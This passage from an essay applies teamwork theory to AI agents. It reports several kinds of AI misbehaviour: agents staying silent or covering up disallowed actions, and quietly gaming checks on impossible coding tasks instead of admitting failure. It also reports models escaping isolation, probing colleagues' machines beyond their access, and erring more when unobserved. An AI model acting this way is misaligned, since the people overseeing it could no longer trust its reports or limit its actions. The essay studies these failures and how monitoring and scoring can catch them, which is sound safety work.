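The misunderstanding may also last longer. In the original version, a surprise eventually reveals it, but an agent that has tracked what the engineer believes could avoid surprising her. Meeting the second challenge, which is for agents to model their partners' intentions and beliefs, would then make things worse, because an agent could use that model to leave gaps in her knowledge as well as to fill them.

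An agent may also be silent without intending to mislead anyone. The model in Google's training run could have stopped mentioning shortcuts simply because the penalty made certain words less likely. The engineer would be equally uninformed whether or not the silence was deliberate. She can protect herself in both cases by comparing the two tables, because the count does not depend on what the agent reports. Lindsey notes that AI systems have attempted to cover up disallowed actions, so the engineer has some reason to make the comparison even when the agent's report looks complete.

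### Open and hidden withdrawal

The Basic Compact allows a partner to leave, provided it tells the others first. If the agent announces that it cannot convert 300 payments and won't continue, the engineer loses its help but knows where the work stands, so she can fix the payments herself, assign them to someone else or postpone the launch. If it stops trying to convert them but keeps reporting progress, she doesn't know that she has lost its help.

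Levesque and colleagues' example of a two-car convoy illustrates the damage. Bob can follow Alice with confidence because she would tell him if there were no longer any point. In a hidden withdrawal, she has dropped the goal but wants him to think she hasn't. Her car may look the same from behind in either case, so Bob can no longer infer from her driving that she is worth following.

The impossible coding problems come close to testing this part of the Compact. An honest agent would withdraw openly by reporting that it can't solve the problem. An agent that games the check without explaining what it did has abandoned the real task while appearing to complete it. By that standard, Mythos Preview broke the Compact in up to 37.5 per cent of cases without a warning and up to 20 per cent with one.

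People can give an agent more reason to say openly that it is withdrawing from a task. If a grader gives no credit for an accurate report of failure, training rewards the agent for anything that looks like success. DeepSeek v4 Pro was sensitive to partial credit, which suggests that scoring matters, but a company would have to test which scoring rules encourage honest reports.

### People have private aims too

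Members of human teams don't have identical aims either. A surgeon may want to finish early, and a junior doctor may want to impress her. Drivers with separate destinations still coordinate well. Organisations also have long experience with partners who might cheat. Banks require two signatures for large payments, and auditors compare a company's accounts with its bank statements instead of asking the finance director whether they are accurate.

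This reply shows that partners with different aims can still work together. It also points to useful methods, such as an auditor's use of independent evidence, which resembles the engineer's count of the two tables. But much of what keeps people honest works poorly on a machine. A doctor who hides a mistake risks her licence and her colleagues' respect, whereas an agent has no licence to lose, and its users may not be able to tell whether the threat of losing future work affects it.

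Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose each of three human reviewers would overlook a certain kind of cheating 20 per cent of the time. If their lapses are independent, all three will miss it in 0.2³ of cases, or 0.8 per cent. Three copies of one model may share the same disposition to overlook it, so the chance that all three miss it could be close to 20 per cent. Sorkin and Woods found a similar weakness when an operator and an alarm receive correlated information.

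### Holding the limits from outside

Engineers can also reply that good aims aren't essential if something outside the agent prevents serious harm, as Klein and colleagues' policies were meant to do. The shop's engineer doesn't need to know why her agent tries to delete the old table if the database rejects the command.

This is probably the best reply for specific, irreversible actions, but it is weaker as a general guarantee. OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them, and Anthropic's reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment. Ward complains that throughout such incidents, the safeguard was something a person could switch off. Agents don't have to defeat a well-built limit if people sometimes build limits badly or remove them for a test.

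Better monitoring can close some of the gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model working on long tasks inside the company had taken unwanted actions. The company paused access, added safeguards and replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one case they missed, the model found a resource missing and, without a good reason, explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines. Because the company already knew about these situations, the replay is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would work in new ones.

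Outside control also takes substantial resources. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, its new monitoring uses 20 per cent of compute. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

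Those are the two industries where Hollnagel and Woods began, and neither relies on containment alone. A reactor's containment building limits the damage from an accident, but operators still need instruments they can trust. Likewise, an agent behind strong limits may be safe to use without being much of a team player.

### When the machine has simply misunderstood

Many failures can be explained without differing aims. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers gave agents plausible but wrong advice about how to do a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on a set of computer tasks fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent. Warning the agent to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. The agent failed because it followed its user's proposed method too readily, which is nearly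 the opposite of pursuing its own aim.

Some of the actions in OpenAI's internal records may be equally innocent. In one case, commands kept hanging, so the model issued a command to forcibly end every process it had permission to end. This could be a determined attempt to finish whatever the consequences, but it could just as well be a crude fix that an impatient programmer might try.

The ten challenges remain good advice for failures like these. An agent that asks why its user prefers a method, or says it doubts the method will work, should do better than one that silently complies. A company that treated every mistake as disloyalty would put its effort into surveillance when asking a clarifying question would have taken less work.

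The two kinds of failure call for different responses, but the engineer cannot tell from the 300 missing payments which one occurred. If the agent omitted them because it misunderstood what counted as success, she should explain the purpose of the job and rely on its next report somewhat more. If it omitted them to finish sooner, she should rely on its reports less.

Experiments like the one on DeepSeek v4 Pro offer a way to tell a misunderstanding from a difference in aims. Researchers can repeat a task while changing only how likely the agent thinks a check is. An agent that has misunderstood the job should make the same mistake at about the same rate in every version. If the mistake becomes more common when the agent expects nobody to look, misunderstanding alone can't explain the increase.
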